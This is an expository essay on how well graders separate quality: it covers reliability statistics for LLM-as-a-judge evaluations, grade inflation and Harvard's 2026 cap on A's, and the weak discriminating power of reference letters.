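AUC needs a criterion that divides the works into strong and weak. Collot and colleagues point out that it doesn't depend on how many works are strong, which is an advantage over kappa. But it can hide the difference between misordered pairs and ties. With the top three of the six essays counted as strong, the noisy judge and the judge who ties ten pairs both have an AUC of 0.67. The noisy judge puts three of the nine strong-weak pairs in the wrong order, while the other judge puts none in the wrong order but ties six. Reporting the share of ties next to the AUC would distinguish them.

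### How many levels of quality can a judge distinguish?

Specialists in educational testing often ask how many levels of quality a set of scores can separate. They start from the separation index G, which compares the true spread of the works with the error in measuring them. *Reliability, Separation, Strata Statistics* gives the formulas:

G = true standard deviation / measurement error

reliability = G² / (1 + G²)

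strata = (4G + 1) / 3

Suppose the works' true quality has a standard deviation of one mark and the typical error is half a mark. Then G is 2, the reliability is 0.80, and the number of strata is 3. The strata formula assumes that the useful range of quality is about four standard deviations plus one error, here 4.5 marks, and that the centers of neighboring levels must be three errors apart, here 1.5 marks. So even if the judge uses a ten-point scale, its scores support only about three levels, such as weak, middling and strong. A reliability of 0.90 gives a G of 3 and about four levels, while 0.50 gives fewer than two.

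Scores can separate works reliably and still put them in the wrong order. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, had 17 small open models rate 1,600 news summaries that eight people had already rated. The models' combined ratings had a separation reliability of 0.95, compared with 0.86 for the people. By the formula above, the models distinguished about six levels and the people fewer than four. But the models' quality estimates correlated at only 0.37 with the human estimates.

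Some of the models' advantage comes from averaging 17 judges instead of eight, which cancels more error. If the errors were independent, one model would have a reliability of about 0.52 and one person about 0.43. The low correlation is harder to dismiss. If every model preferred longer summaries, for example, their combined scores would reliably separate the summaries by length.

Consistency over repeated runs has the same weakness, since a judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly consistent. Two of the judges that Norman and colleagues tested had test-retest reliability above 0.95 but strongly favored an answer because of its position in the pair.

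Reliability also depends on how much the works vary in quality. Zhu calculated a related coefficient, KR-20, from Claude Haiku 4.5's checklist verdicts and got 0.522. The error-free verdicts on the same answers gave 0.523, so a perfect marker would have looked no more reliable. Zhu then simulated a judge with the same error rate on sets of answers that varied more or less in quality, and the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. A team that reports a separation index should therefore say how much the works differed, and calculate the same figure from the criterion marks if it has them.

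### Item response models

Item response models come from exam design, where they estimate students' ability and the difficulty of the questions together. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, apply one to seven model judges. The work takes the place of the student, and each wording of the judge's prompt takes the place of a question. The probability that a work of quality θ scores at least k is

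P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − βₖ)))

The threshold βₖ is the quality at which a work has an even chance of scoring k or more. The discrimination parameter α sets how quickly that chance rises with quality. If α is 2, a work one unit above the threshold has an 88% chance of reaching the score and a work one unit below it has a 12% chance. If α is 0.5, the chances are 62% and 38%, so the score is weak evidence of which work is better.

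Unlike a correlation, a fitted model has thresholds that show which parts of the scale the judge uses, and it estimates the quality of each work with its own margin of error. It also lets us compare prompts to see how much the results depend on wording. Choi and colleagues tried prompts with typos, extra line breaks and synonyms, and measured how much quality varied among summaries with the same fluency score. That spread differed across prompts by 6% for GPT-4o and by 60% for the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

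But α can mislead despite its name, because the model infers θ from the judge's own scores. α therefore describes how sharply those scores respond to whatever the judge is tracking, which may not be quality. When Choi and colleagues had the models rate generated and edited images, the estimates were the most reliable in the study, at 0.80 to 0.96, but their correlation with human ratings was close to zero.

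Low reliability is ambiguous too. Choi and colleagues attribute any value under 0.7 to fundamental limits of the model, but Zhu objects that the value also depends on how much the works differ. One of Choi's results makes this objection plausible. All seven models scored between 0.34 and 0.53 when judging whether chat replies were understandable. If nearly all the replies were understandable, even a perfect judge would have scored badly.

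Many-facet Rasch models, the kind that Cong and colleagues used, have no α:

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − ρ − τₖ

In a Rasch model of this kind, the odds of a score of k instead of k − 1 depend on the quality of the work, the difficulty of the criterion (δ), the severity of the judge (ρ) and the size of the step to k (τₖ). The model assumes that all judges discriminate equally, so it is better at measuring their severity than their discrimination. It can also reveal faults in the scale. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) fitted Rasch models to nine language models' ratings of how hateful social media comments were. On the questions about violence and genocide, the steps were in the wrong order, which means that some answers were not the most likely choice at any level of hatefulness. The language models still agreed well with each other. Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected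 measure of agreement, was 0.76 for the violence question.

All of these models still require a criterion. In *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) prove that a judge's pass-or-fail verdicts alone can show which of several AI systems gives better answers, under fairly mild assumptions. With three or more score levels, the scores alone generally cannot determine the ranking, even with unlimited data.

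### Pooled correlations

Suppose a class writes on two topics, and the essays on one are much better than those on the other. If a judge gives the better group higher scores, its scores will correlate with the panel's even if it can't rank two essays on the same topic.

Landesberg found this pattern in a sample of 5,000 prompts, each with four candidate answers. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 across the whole dataset, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. It picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for random choice. Its picks achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect judge would have achieved.

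We can work out how much of the pooled correlation came from ranking answers to the same prompt. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores, so

pooled r = √(0.74 × 0.81) × r between + √(0.26 × 0.19) × r within

The second term is 0.22 × 0.27, or about 0.06 out of a total of 0.47. A judge that could not tell which answer was best could have reached 0.77 just by predicting which prompts tend to get good answers.

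GPT-5 gave equal scores to 66.5% of the pairs, which made the choice harder. It chose correctly in 67.6% of the pairs that neither it nor the reference tied, but in only 55.2% when its ties counted as half correct. When Landesberg recalibrated the scores of five judges without changing their order, the pooled correlation rose by about 23% on average, but the quality of the choices hardly changed.

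All five judges had a higher pooled correlation than within-prompt correlation, though the best, GPT-5.2, still reached 0.70 within prompts. Landesberg accepts pooled correlations for comparing whole AI systems over many prompts, where the average level is what matters. If a class writes on a single topic, the pooled and within-topic correlations are the same.

### How the sample and the criterion distort a correlation

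Range restriction lowers a correlation when the sample covers only part of the range of quality. If the judge's errors stay the same size and the standard deviation of quality shrinks to u times its original value, the correlation becomes

new r = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If a judge's errors stay the same size, halving the spread of quality in the work lowers a correlation of 0.70 to 0.35/√0.6325, or about 0.44. A judge might therefore do well on all the applicants for a prize and much worse on the shortlist. The 0.44 needs no correction if the judge's job is to rank the shortlist.

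Testing a judge only on very good and very bad work inflates the correlation. If quality follows a bell curve and we drop the middle half of the essays, a correlation of 0.70 rises to about 0.80. Adding deliberately bad work can inflate it much more. Landesberg added answers from a model instructed to be unhelpful, and the pooled correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82. The judge ordered 98.2% of the easy pairs correctly, but it was no better than before at ranking the original answers. An AUC for excellent against terrible essays can be inflated in the same way.

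A noisy criterion lowers a correlation, which statisticians call attenuation. With random errors in the panel's marks,

observed r = true r × √(reliability of the criterion)

If the panel's reliability is 0.64, even a perfect judge can't be expected to correlate above 0.80 with it. A second panel of the same quality would correlate only 0.64 with the first. A model can therefore beat this human ceiling if its scores correlate above 0.80 with true quality.

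Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the panel's reliability estimates the true correlation, but only if the panel's errors are random. If a model shares the panel's bias toward long essays, the estimate will be too high. Random error was probably not the main problem in Cong and colleagues' study, where the seven largest models had a rank correlation of 0.41 with the estimates from all eight people (three experts and five crowd workers) and 0.69 with those from the experts alone. The full panel's reliability was 0.86, so random error should have reduced the correlation by only about 7%. It is more likely that the crowd workers were rating something different from what the experts and the models were rating.

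### Statistics for choosing, passing and revising

The table gives a minimum for each use of feedback.

| Use | Statistics to report | Statistics that can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best of several works | Tau-b or pairwise accuracy within each task, share of ties, how often the top choice is right | Exact agreement, pooled correlation |
| Passing or failing one work | Shares of good and bad works passed at the actual pass mark, difference in averages | Accuracy when most works pass, correlation, AUC |
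| Revising a draft | Pairwise accuracy on drafts of the same work, correlation for each sub-score | Any single figure for overall scores |

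## What does grade inflation destroy, and what does it leave intact?

Human graders bunched their scores long before language models began marking essays. *An Improved Grade Cap Amendment* (Schwartz, 2026) describes an 1894 Harvard report, written eleven years after the university introduced letter grades, which complained that instructors sometimes gave A's and B's "too readily". People usually call this grade inflation, a term that covers both leniency, which is a rise in the average grade, and compression, which is a loss of distinctions between students. Leniency alone doesn't change how students rank until grades reach the top of the scale.

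### Hitting the ceiling

The six essays in the earlier table deserved marks of 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9 out of 10. A teacher who adds one point to every mark keeps all fifteen pairs in order. Adding two points would give the best essay 11, but the scale stops at 10, so the best two essays tie. Adding five gives four essays a 10, and the six pairs among them tie.

Rinard (2026), who teaches philosophy at Harvard, reports a similar change in the department's courses in *I Voted for the Cap on A's*: 30% of students got A's in 2015–16, and 66% did in 2025–26. If we draw two of these grades at random from the same year, the chance that both are A's rose from roughly 9% (0.30²) to 44% (0.66²). The chance that exactly one is an A hardly changed, from 42% to 45%. The chance that neither is an A, the only case where differences among the lower grades can still separate the two students, fell from 49% to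 12%.

The line between A and lower grades separates about as many pairs of students as before, but it used to mark off the top third and now marks off the bottom third. Grades are still nearly as useful to an employer who only wants to avoid weak students, but much less useful to a prize committee looking for the best ones.

*Re-Centering Academics at Harvard College*, by Harvard's dean of undergraduate education (Claybaugh, 2025), distinguishes grade inflation from grade compression. A's made up 24% of all grades at the college in 2005 and 60.2% in 2025. This is compression whatever the cause. It is also inflation unless 60.2% of the work was exceptional, which we can't tell from the grades alone.

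Averaging many grades recovers some of the lost distinctions, but top students' averages also bunch near the maximum. In 2025 the cutoff for Harvard's highest honors was a grade point average (GPA) of 3.989 out of 4. A student with one A-minus (3.67) and 31 As stays just above the cutoff at 3.990, while a second A-minus in place of an A lowers the average to 3.979. KFGO's *When an "A" used to mean something* reports that 55 students tied that year for a prize for the highest GPA, which used to go to one or two. Harvard's Subcommittee on Grading (2026) argues in *A proposal for updating grading policies* that the small remaining differences between GPAs reflect noise in grading more than performance.

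### An experiment with hiring managers

Pu, Abel and Carpenter (2026) tested inflation and compression separately in *Grade Inflation and the Interpretation of Labor Market Signals*. They gave 200 college students and recent graduates a math test and picked 18 of them, a man and a woman at each of nine performance levels. Another 926 people, roughly representative of US adults, played hiring managers. Each evaluated nine candidates, knowing only their gender and letter grade.

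Some managers saw nine grades, from C-minus to A-plus. Others saw the same performances sorted into B-minus, B and B-plus, and the rest saw them sorted into A-minus, A and A-plus. The two three-grade scales are equally informative, and the researchers explained all three scales to every manager. Managers estimated each candidate's test score and then set a wage. They earned more when the wage was close to the candidate's math score on the SAT, a college admissions test that stood in for ability.

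In the researchers' model, a sensible manager sets

wage = w × (ability suggested by the grade) + (1 − w) × (prior belief), with w = σₚ² / (σₚ² + σ_g²)

The prior belief is the manager's guess at the candidates' average ability before seeing any grades. The manager's uncertainty about a candidate is σₚ² at that stage and σ_g² after seeing the grade. Coarser grades increase σ_g², so the manager should give the prior more weight.

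| | C− to A+ | B−, B, B+ | A−, A, A+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on prior belief | 0.07 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| Weight on the grade | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Change in wage, top third of candidates | | −39 | −18 |
| Change in wage, bottom third | | +51 | +63 |

Wages are in SAT points, and the changes are relative to the nine-grade scale. Managers relied more on their priors when grades were coarse, and wages fell for strong candidates and rose for weak ones. But the test correlated with SAT scores at only 0.54, so the model's ideal manager would have put about 75% of the weight on the prior under every scale. Managers who saw nine grades gave far too much weight to a single math test.

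Matching got slightly worse. The average gap between wage and ability was 22% of the average wage with nine grades and about 1.5 percentage points higher with three. The small loss is unsurprising because merging nine equally common grades into three equal groups still separates 27 of every 36 pairs of candidates with different grades and keeps 90% of the variance in candidates' ranks. The loss is probably larger when two-thirds of the grades are the same, as at Harvard.

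Managers also preferred A's to B's when the two scales were equally coarse. They placed the cutoffs for both scales in nearly the same places, so they seem to have understood that the scales were equivalent. Yet they gave candidates with A-range grades estimated scores 4.3 to 4.6 percentage points higher, and wages at least 12 points higher on average, than candidates with the matching B-range grades. Pu and colleagues suggest that managers treated the A candidates as an unusually strong group. Managers also gave A's more weight when setting wages, but this difference is significant only at the 10% level.

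Managers' stereotypes affected wages more when grades were coarser. For each point by which a manager expected men to outscore women, the wage gap widened by 0.32 points under the nine-grade scale, 0.55 with B's and 0.64 with A's. There was no significant wage gap overall because some managers expected women to do better. A reader who gets a 7 for every proposal may likewise rely on what they already think of the applicants.

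### Readers who don't correct for leniency

Readers who know how lenient a grader is can, in principle, correct for it. In *Inflated Applicants*, Swift, Moore and colleagues (2013) tested whether experts do this by asking 23 admissions staff at a selective university to choose four of nine fictional applicants to a business school. The applicants came from colleges with average GPAs of 2.4, 3.0 or 3.6, and each applicant's GPA was 0.3 below the college's average, equal to it or 0.3 above it. The instructions described the colleges as similar in quality and selectivity, and each file stated how far the applicant's GPA was from the average.

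| College's average GPA | Applicant 0.3 below | At the average | 0.3 above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 0% | 9% | 26% |
| 3.0 | 4% | 57% | 87% |
| 3.6 | 30% | 91% | 96% |

The percentages are the shares of applicants the staff admitted. Overall, they admitted 72% of applicants from the lenient colleges and 12% from the strict ones. A below-average student from a lenient college had a slightly better chance of admission than an above-average student from a strict one.

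The sample is small, and some of the staff may not have believed that the colleges were equally good. But Swift and colleagues found the same tendency in executives' promotion decisions and in the records of real business schools. Inflation without compression therefore preserves comparisons between students with the same grader, but in practice it distorts comparisons across graders. Scoring one draft with a lenient model and another with a severe one would probably distort the comparison in the same way.

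### Did grades lose their value as they rose?

Pattison, Grodsky and Muller (2013) argue in *Is the Sky Falling?* that the way to detect harmful inflation is to check whether grades still predict students' later outcomes. Using nationally representative samples, they found that the signalling power of grades had weakened little, if at all, in the decades after 1972. Inside Higher Ed reported that, among college graduates, the link between higher grades and entering a prestigious profession stayed about the same, while the link between grades and pay weakened only slightly.

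The study is less reassuring about colleges than it first appears. Grades rose in high schools, but the researchers found that the average at four-year colleges fell from 2.73 in 1972 to 2.33 in 1992. Stuart Rojstaczer, a retired Duke professor who has written extensively on grade inflation, told Inside Higher Ed that the data must contain a "huge error", since every other published paper on the period had found a rise. The researchers rechecked their figures and stood by them, explaining that averages depend heavily on which colleges and students one counts. Whoever is right, an average of 2.33 or even 3 is far below the maximum, so the study can't show whether grades still predict much when the median graduate has a 3.83, as at Harvard now.

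There is some evidence that inflated grades don't separate strong students from weak ones. Admissions deans at law and medical schools told the Harvard subcommittee that they relied on entrance exams more than they would like, and one called Harvard's grades "almost useless". The deans had no stake in defending the old system, but they were giving impressions, not a measurement like Pattison's.

### Why schools might blur grades on purpose

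Economists can explain grade compression without assuming that anyone is careless. Suppose a third of a school's graduates are strong, and employers hire anyone with at least an even chance of being strong. If the school grades honestly, employers hire a third of the class. If it gives A's to all the strong graduates and an equal number of weak ones, an A means a 50% chance of being strong, and employers hire two-thirds of the class. Employers who know the policy aren't deceived, but they can no longer tell the strong graduates with A's from the weak ones.

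*A Signaling Theory of Grade Inflation* (Chan, Li and Suen, 2005) considers employers who can't tell whether a school has many good students or just gives easy grades. Schools then inflate grades to help their mediocre students, and inflation at one school makes it easier for others to do the same. All the schools would be better off if they could commit to honest grading.

Boleslavsky and Cotton (2012) reach a more favorable conclusion in *Grade Inflation and Education Quality*. In the example above, each strong graduate lets the school pass off one weak graduate as strong, so blurring grades gives schools an extra reason to produce strong graduates. If schools respond by investing in teaching, employers can make better hires even though grades are less informative. This result assumes that employers can see both the grading policy and the investment. If students' ability is fixed, employers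 lose out in the same model.

Individual instructors compete for students and worry about course evaluations, and about half of those Claybaugh surveyed said they couldn't give the grades students had earned. Many of them presumably know which students are better but don't report it.

### Harvard's cap on A's

In May 2026 Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences (FAS) voted 458 to 201 to limit the A's in each course to 20% of its undergraduates, plus four, starting in fall 2027. According to Harvard FAS's *Faculty decisively approve grading changes*, a seminar of 10 could have up to six A's and a lecture course of 150 could have up to 34. The policy doesn't limit A-minuses, and courses can opt out by grading students only as satisfactory or unsatisfactory.

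The subcommittee argued mainly that no instructor can fix the problem alone, because a strict grader loses students to lenient ones. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Faculty Approve a Cap on A Grades* cites a survey in which 85% of student respondents rejected the cap. Some professors feared that the cap would discourage collaboration in small classes.

The cap may restore fewer distinctions than its supporters hope. About two-thirds of letter grades are now A's and almost 85% are A's or A-minuses, so two grades picked at random match roughly half the time. The subcommittee expects A's to fall to about a third of grades. If all the displaced A's become A-minuses, about 40% of pairs will still match, and A-minus will be the most common grade. The cap would still separate top students much more clearly, because the share of pairs with two A's would drop from 44% to about 11%.

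Schwartz, a Harvard physicist, objected that the four extra A's undo the reform in small classes. If instructors give as many A's as the rule allows, the share of A's would fall from 77% to 71% in classes of up to 12 students, and from 61% to 27% in larger classes. Schwartz proposed a limit of 0.2N + 0.6√N A's, rounded up, for a class of N students. The square root term allows for chance variation in how many top students enroll. Under this limit, at most 51% of all grades in small classes would be A's. The faculty kept the original formula.

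A separate vote, 498 to 157, replaced GPA with average percentile rank for deciding honors and prizes. Someone who finishes in position r from the bottom of a class of n gets a percentile rank of

(r − 1) / (n − 1)

Tied students each receive the average of their positions. In a course of 100 with 20 A's and 80 A-minuses, an A-minus gives a percentile rank of about 40%. With 70 A's and 30 A-minuses, it gives about 15%. In *Revisions to Proposal for Updating Grading Policies*, Harvard's Standing Committee on Undergraduate Educational Policy (2026) also proposed encouraging instructors to submit finer scores, which would separate students with the same letter grade.

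When the subcommittee applied percentile ranks to the class of 2025, students were no longer bunched at the top, and the new ranking correlated with the GPA ranking at 0.94. This shows that percentile ranks spread students out, but not that they order them better. When the subcommittee asked whether the change would be unfair to some fields, it acknowledged that deciding which ranking was fairer would need "some notion of ground truth", which it did not have.

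### Strong classes and hard courses

*Where the Grade Cap Falls Flat* (2026), an editorial in the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson, objects that holding courses to the same standard does not mean they should have the same distribution of grades. For example, Math 55, a famously demanding course, admits only students with substantial preparation, and the university orchestra holds auditions. If 50 of the best students at Harvard take a course together, the cap allows at most 14 of them to get an A. Percentile rank has the same fault, because someone has to come last even in the strongest class.

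As a partial answer, the subcommittee's February proposal would have let the instructors of an easier and a harder course agree, with their department's permission, to move some A's from the easier course to the harder one. But somebody must first work out which course has the stronger students. *Informative Grading Requires Cross-Course Comparability* (Gans and Kominers, 2026) shows why a grade alone can't reveal this. Suppose performance equals ability minus the course's difficulty. A student with an ability of 8 in a course of difficulty 4 performs at 4, and a student with an ability of 6 in a course of difficulty 1 performs at 5. If every course applies the same standard and a grade boundary lies between 4 and 5, the weaker student gets the higher grade. Gans and Kominers prove that when courses differ enough in difficulty, a common standard can rule out these reversals only by giving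 everyone the same grade.

Higher grades can still indicate higher ability on average if students are assigned to courses at random, but this may fail when ambitious students choose the hard ones. Whole transcripts are more informative because they show how the same students did in different courses. If students who take two courses do three points worse in one of them, that course is probably three points harder, and one can adjust everyone's grades accordingly. This works only if enough students take both courses and grades vary within each. Gans and Kominers see a drawback in grade caps because caps make a grade's meaning depend more on who else enrolled. They prefer to set a target for a course's average grade and report its difficulty.

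Caps can also change what instructors measure. The Harvard Crimson's *As the Grade Cap Looms, Arts and Performance-Based Classes Prepare to 'Nudge'* (2026) describes some Harvard arts courses that are already replacing "vibes-based" grading with more concrete metrics. The editorial board worries that punctuality and short written assignments will decide who gets an A. Rinard has a better plan for a course on happiness. Written exams will determine whether a student's grade is in the A range, and very hard multiple-choice exams will separate A from A-minus. The multiple-choice exams will give the instructor new evidence about the strongest students, which a quota alone doesn't.

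### Forcing a model to rank

Imposing a quota on a model's scores, by telling it to rank a batch of essays or to give only one in five a 9 or above, will always spread the scores out, whatever made them bunch. How accurate the new scores are depends on how well the model could already tell the essays apart.

The flat judge from the six-essay table gave every essay a 6, for a mean squared error of 4.67. Suppose it instead shuffled the panel's actual marks and gave one to each essay. The scores would have exactly the right average and spread, but the expected mean squared error would double to 9.33 and the expected AUC would still be 0.5. A user would be worse off, because the scores would now look informative.

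The judge who squeezed the same essays between 5.5 and 6.5 still kept them in order, so forcing those scores apart makes the order easier to see. Harvard's instructors are probably closer to this case, because many have exam totals behind their letter grades. To find out whether a model can separate works it originally tied, one can make it choose between them in pairs and compare its choices with the criterion. If it is right about half the time, the forced ranking has added only noise.

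Even an accurate forced ranking only compares works within a batch. It can identify the best of several drafts, but it can't show whether a draft passes, since the best essay in a poor batch still comes first. A student with a single essay has nothing to rank it against. Including a few works of known quality in every batch would help, just as students who take two courses make it possible to compare the courses.

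## Why do reference letters so often fail to separate candidates?

People who read hundreds of reference letters often complain that they can't tell the candidates apart, even though letters, unlike grades, have no top mark. A professor who has called one student excellent can still explain why the next one is better. Reference letters are the closest human precedent for the comments a language model writes on a draft, since in both cases an assessor describes quality in prose.

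In *Letters of recommendation*, Baxter, Brock and colleagues (1981) examined 80 letters about 40 applicants to graduate school. They identified three separate failures, calling the descriptions "nondiscriminative, nonconsensual, and nondifferentiating".

### Three failures

A letter is nondiscriminative if its writer would have described other candidates in much the same way. Letters are nonconsensual if two writers describe the same candidate differently. "Nondifferentiating" most naturally means that a writer gives the same praise to all of one candidate's qualities, such as intelligence, diligence and tact.

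Suppose two professors each write letters for Ana and Ben. If both professors call both students excellent, they agree but don't discriminate between the students. If one prefers Ana and the other prefers Ben, each discriminates but they disagree. If both rate Ana higher by the same amount on every quality, they discriminate and agree, but don't differentiate between qualities.

Pajo (1996), in *Reference Reports*, a doctoral thesis, gives more detail about the 1981 study. A panel of judges rated the letters, and one writer's letters about different students agreed more than different writers' letters about the same student. A simple model shows what this means:

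strength of letter = candidate's quality + writer's habit + everything else

If the three parts are independent and have variances C, W and E, then

correlation between two letters about one candidate = C / (C + W + E)

correlation between two letters by one writer = W / (C + W + E)

The finding implies that W is larger than C, so a reader would learn more about the writer than about the student. For example, if C is 20% of the total, W is 35% and E is 45%, two letters about the same student by different writers correlate at only 0.20. A reader who compares students using letters from a single writer does somewhat better, because the writer's habit is the same in every letter and cancels out. The students' quality then accounts for 20/65, or 31%, of what remains.

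Pajo doubts that the study supports firm conclusions, because the judges agreed only moderately about the letters, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.79. But random disagreement among judges would weaken both comparisons, so it doesn't explain why letters by the same writer came out more alike. A better objection is that one professor's students may really resemble each other, since they often chose the same subject and the same kind of project. To rule this out, several writers would have to describe the same group of students.

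Baxter and colleagues doubted that the letters failed to separate students because the writers barely knew them. Pajo reports that the longer writers had known the applicant, the less clearly their letters distinguished between applicants and the less they agreed with one another.

Other studies also found little consensus. Pajo describes one from 1952 in which Mosel and Goheen collected 2,500 reference questionnaires on 904 applicants for civil service jobs. Of the correlations between referees rating the same applicants, 80% were below 0.40. Averaging several references helps, but not by much. If any two correlate at 0.40, the average of three has a reliability of

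(3 × 0.40) / (1 + 2 × 0.40) = 0.67

By the strata formula for essay scores, this is enough to separate about two levels of quality.

Some disagreement between referees is legitimate, because a supervisor and a friend see different sides of a person. In a later study by Mosel and Goheen, supervisors' and acquaintances' ratings of government printers correlated at −0.12, and it might be best to ask whose ratings better predict job performance. Different viewpoints are a weaker justification for disagreement in the graduate school letters, whose writers, Pajo suggests, held similar positions.

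### Do letters predict anything?

Pajo combined earlier studies of references and found an average correlation of 0.15 with later performance, or 0.32 after corrections for distortions such as range restriction and attenuation. If references and performance follow bell curves, the candidate with the better reference in a random pair will perform better about 55% of the time at a correlation of 0.15 and 60% at 0.32.

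*A Meta‐analysis of Letters of Recommendation in College and Graduate Admissions* (Kuncel, Kochevar and Ones, 2014) found that letters correlated positively but weakly with most measures of students' later performance. For comparison, *Rethinking Graduate Admissions*, a review of the research, reports that undergraduate grades correlate at 0.28 with graduate grades and 0.25 with faculty ratings. When a committee already has an applicant's grades and scores on the GRE, an admissions exam, letters slightly improve predictions of faculty ratings and PhD completion, but not of graduate grades.

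The result for PhD completion is the most promising. Undergraduate grades and the general GRE predict completion poorly, with correlations of 0.12 to 0.17, presumably because finishing a PhD depends a lot on motivation. A professor who has watched a student struggle with a long project may know something about that student's motivation. But the evidence is thin. According to NeoAcademic's *Do Recommendation Letters Actually Tell Us Anything Useful?*, most of Kuncel and colleagues' analyses summarized only five or six studies.

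Range restriction also makes letters look less predictive than they are. *Predicting Trainee Therapists' Abilities with Letters of Recommendation Part 1* (Hoffman, Jarrard and colleagues, 2021) compared referees' ratings of 45 trainee therapists with how the trainees' first clients rated the therapy. It found no relationship, but the referees' ratings bunched near the top and the sample included only applicants the program had accepted. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that letters may be more useful for identifying applicants to reject than for ranking those who get in.

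### Which remarks are informative?

The useful information in letters seems to be concentrated in a few features. *What aspects of letters of recommendation predict performance in medical school?* tested 76 features of 437 letters, and only seven were related to how students did. At the usual 5% threshold, about four would pass by chance. Three features remained after the researchers took grades and test scores into account. Students were more likely to join the medical honor society if a referee had called them "the best" among their peers, or if they had a letter from an employer or supervisor. Students whose letters contained comments that weren't positive were more likely to finish near the bottom of the class.

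Ordinary praise can also be informative if the reader knows the conventions. Pajo describes a 1962 study in which Peres and Garcia took 170 adjectives from 625 letters about engineers. One group of supervisors rated how well each adjective fitted their best engineer, and another group did the same for their poorest. The ratings differed most for words about mental agility and least for words about cooperation and consideration. Peres and Garcia suggest that referees who doubt an engineer's ability may describe the engineer as a nice person instead. An employer who didn't know this might read the letter as a recommendation.

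Readers also need to know the writer. Hirtle and Kovner (2024) analyzed 6,366 letters for 2,227 new PhDs in economics and finance in *Demographic Differences in Letters of Recommendation for Economics Ph.D. Students*. Candidates whose referees recommended them to a "top" department were more likely to get a first job at one, and they published more in top journals over the next three years. The link with jobs is partly circular, because departments read the letters before hiring. Publications are better evidence, although a job at a top department may help someone publish.

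Women were 8 to 15% less likely than men to get a "top" recommendation. Much of this gap seems to come from differences between letter writers. Female writers recommended fewer candidates of either sex to top departments, and female candidates more often had female writers. A hiring committee that didn't know this would read a severe writer's letter as evidence that the candidate was weak.

Letters may be more useful to employers who know little else about an applicant. *The Value of Reference Letters* (Abel, Burger and Piraino, 2020) tested this in the market for low-skill jobs in South Africa by varying whether applications included a letter from a former employer. Including one raised callbacks by 60%, mostly because of its effect for women. The researchers also found that employers used the information in the letters to select applicants of higher ability, rather than simply favoring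 anyone who had one. In a second experiment, encouraging job seekers to obtain and use a letter led to more interviews and more employment among women. In graduate admissions nearly everyone has letters, so only the contents can help separate candidates.

### Can a better form fix the problem?

Pajo found that highly structured references consistently predicted performance better than unstructured ones, and attributed this to less lenient ratings. One way to add structure is a forced-choice form, which pairs statements that sound equally flattering but differ in how well they predict success. The referee has to choose one from each pair and can't pick the kinder option. Carron and Nash tried this in 1972 with 24 pairs of statements about clerical workers, and the scores correlated at 0.21 with supervisors' ratings four months into the job. For naval officers, an ordinary checklist did better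 than a forced-choice form in one study and worse in the next.

US emergency medicine has run the longest experiment with a standardized letter. By the 1990s, each of its residencies (hospital programs that train new doctors) was getting about 500 applications a year. *A Standardized Letter of Recommendation for Residency Application* (Keim, Rein and colleagues, 1999) reports that program directors complained that "all applicants appear the same" and that writers kept using stronger superlatives. Some programs had begun asking referees to fill in a second form that put the applicant's main traits into categories.

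In 1995 the directors' national council set up a task force to replace the narrative letter. The new form asked for ratings of commitment, work ethic, clinical reasoning and personality, all relative to other applicants in the specialty. To help readers interpret the ratings, writers had to report the student's grade along with how many students had received that grade the previous year, and an overall ranking along with how often they had given each ranking before. They also had to estimate how high their own program would rank the applicant. The form left room for only 150 to 200 words of written comments.

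In an early survey, 75% of 173 respondents said that the form was better than narrative letters at discriminating between candidates, and 7% said it was worse. These were opinions, mostly from the people who had wanted the form. *A 30-year History of the Emergency Medicine Standardized Letter of Evaluation* (Hegarty, Hegarty and colleagues, 2025) also reports some evidence from a direct comparison, in which selection committees interpreted standardized letters faster and with higher inter-rater reliability, meaning that readers agreed more about what a letter meant. The problem in the 1981 study was different, because there the writers disagreed about the candidate. A form can make readers agree about a letter even if its writer judged the candidate wrongly.

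In 2012 the council replaced the adjectives on the form with peer comparisons such as "Top 10%", and renamed it from a letter of "recommendation" to a letter of "evaluation". An electronic version followed in 2016, partly because some writers had been altering the form. In 2022 the council replaced some of the peer comparisons with fixed standards, such as whether a student is "fully entrustable" with a task. Fixed standards are more useful for judging competence, but they separate candidates less well if most of them meet the standard.

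None of these changes made writers equally strict. Hegarty and colleagues report that writers gave higher ratings when they were less experienced, wrote few letters or were assessing their own school's students. Letters by individuals were slightly more generous than letters by groups, except when the individual directed the students' rotation.

The council also tried setting each rating to the midpoint by default and showing a warning when a writer chose an extreme score. Both measures reduced signs of leniency and, unlike a quota, left the final score to the writer. But a midpoint default may move the bunching to the middle of the scale, and a warning may discourage the rare top score that a writer has good reason to give. Testing whether the ratings separated candidates better would require comparing how well they predicted residents' performance before and after the change. Hegarty and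 colleagues cite national data from 2025 that link the letters to residents' later performance ratings and to whether they completed the program. These data are encouraging about the letters in general but don't establish what effect the prompts had.

### Ratings after 27 years of standardized letters

*Variability in Standardized Letters of Evaluation* (Gore, Hegarty and colleagues, 2026) covers 3,687 letters about 1,772 applicants from 2022–23. Faculty at hospitals with an emergency medicine residency wrote 3,526 of them, and faculty elsewhere wrote 161. The table gives the faculty's ratings of applicants' work ethic, a category that also includes dependability and initiative.

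| Rating | Residency-based writers | Other writers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (exceptional) | 49.5% | 70.8% |
| 4 | 36.2% | 25.5% |
| 3 | 12.8% | 3.7% |
| 1 or 2 | 1.4% | 0% |

Two residency-based letters drawn at random have the same rating about 39% of the time, compared with 57% for letters by other writers. The scale has five points, but nearly all the information is in whether a student got a 5, a 4 or a 3. Ratings may be even more bunched among letters as a whole, because Gore and colleagues excluded writers who had written fewer than five letters the year before, and infrequent writers tend to be generous.

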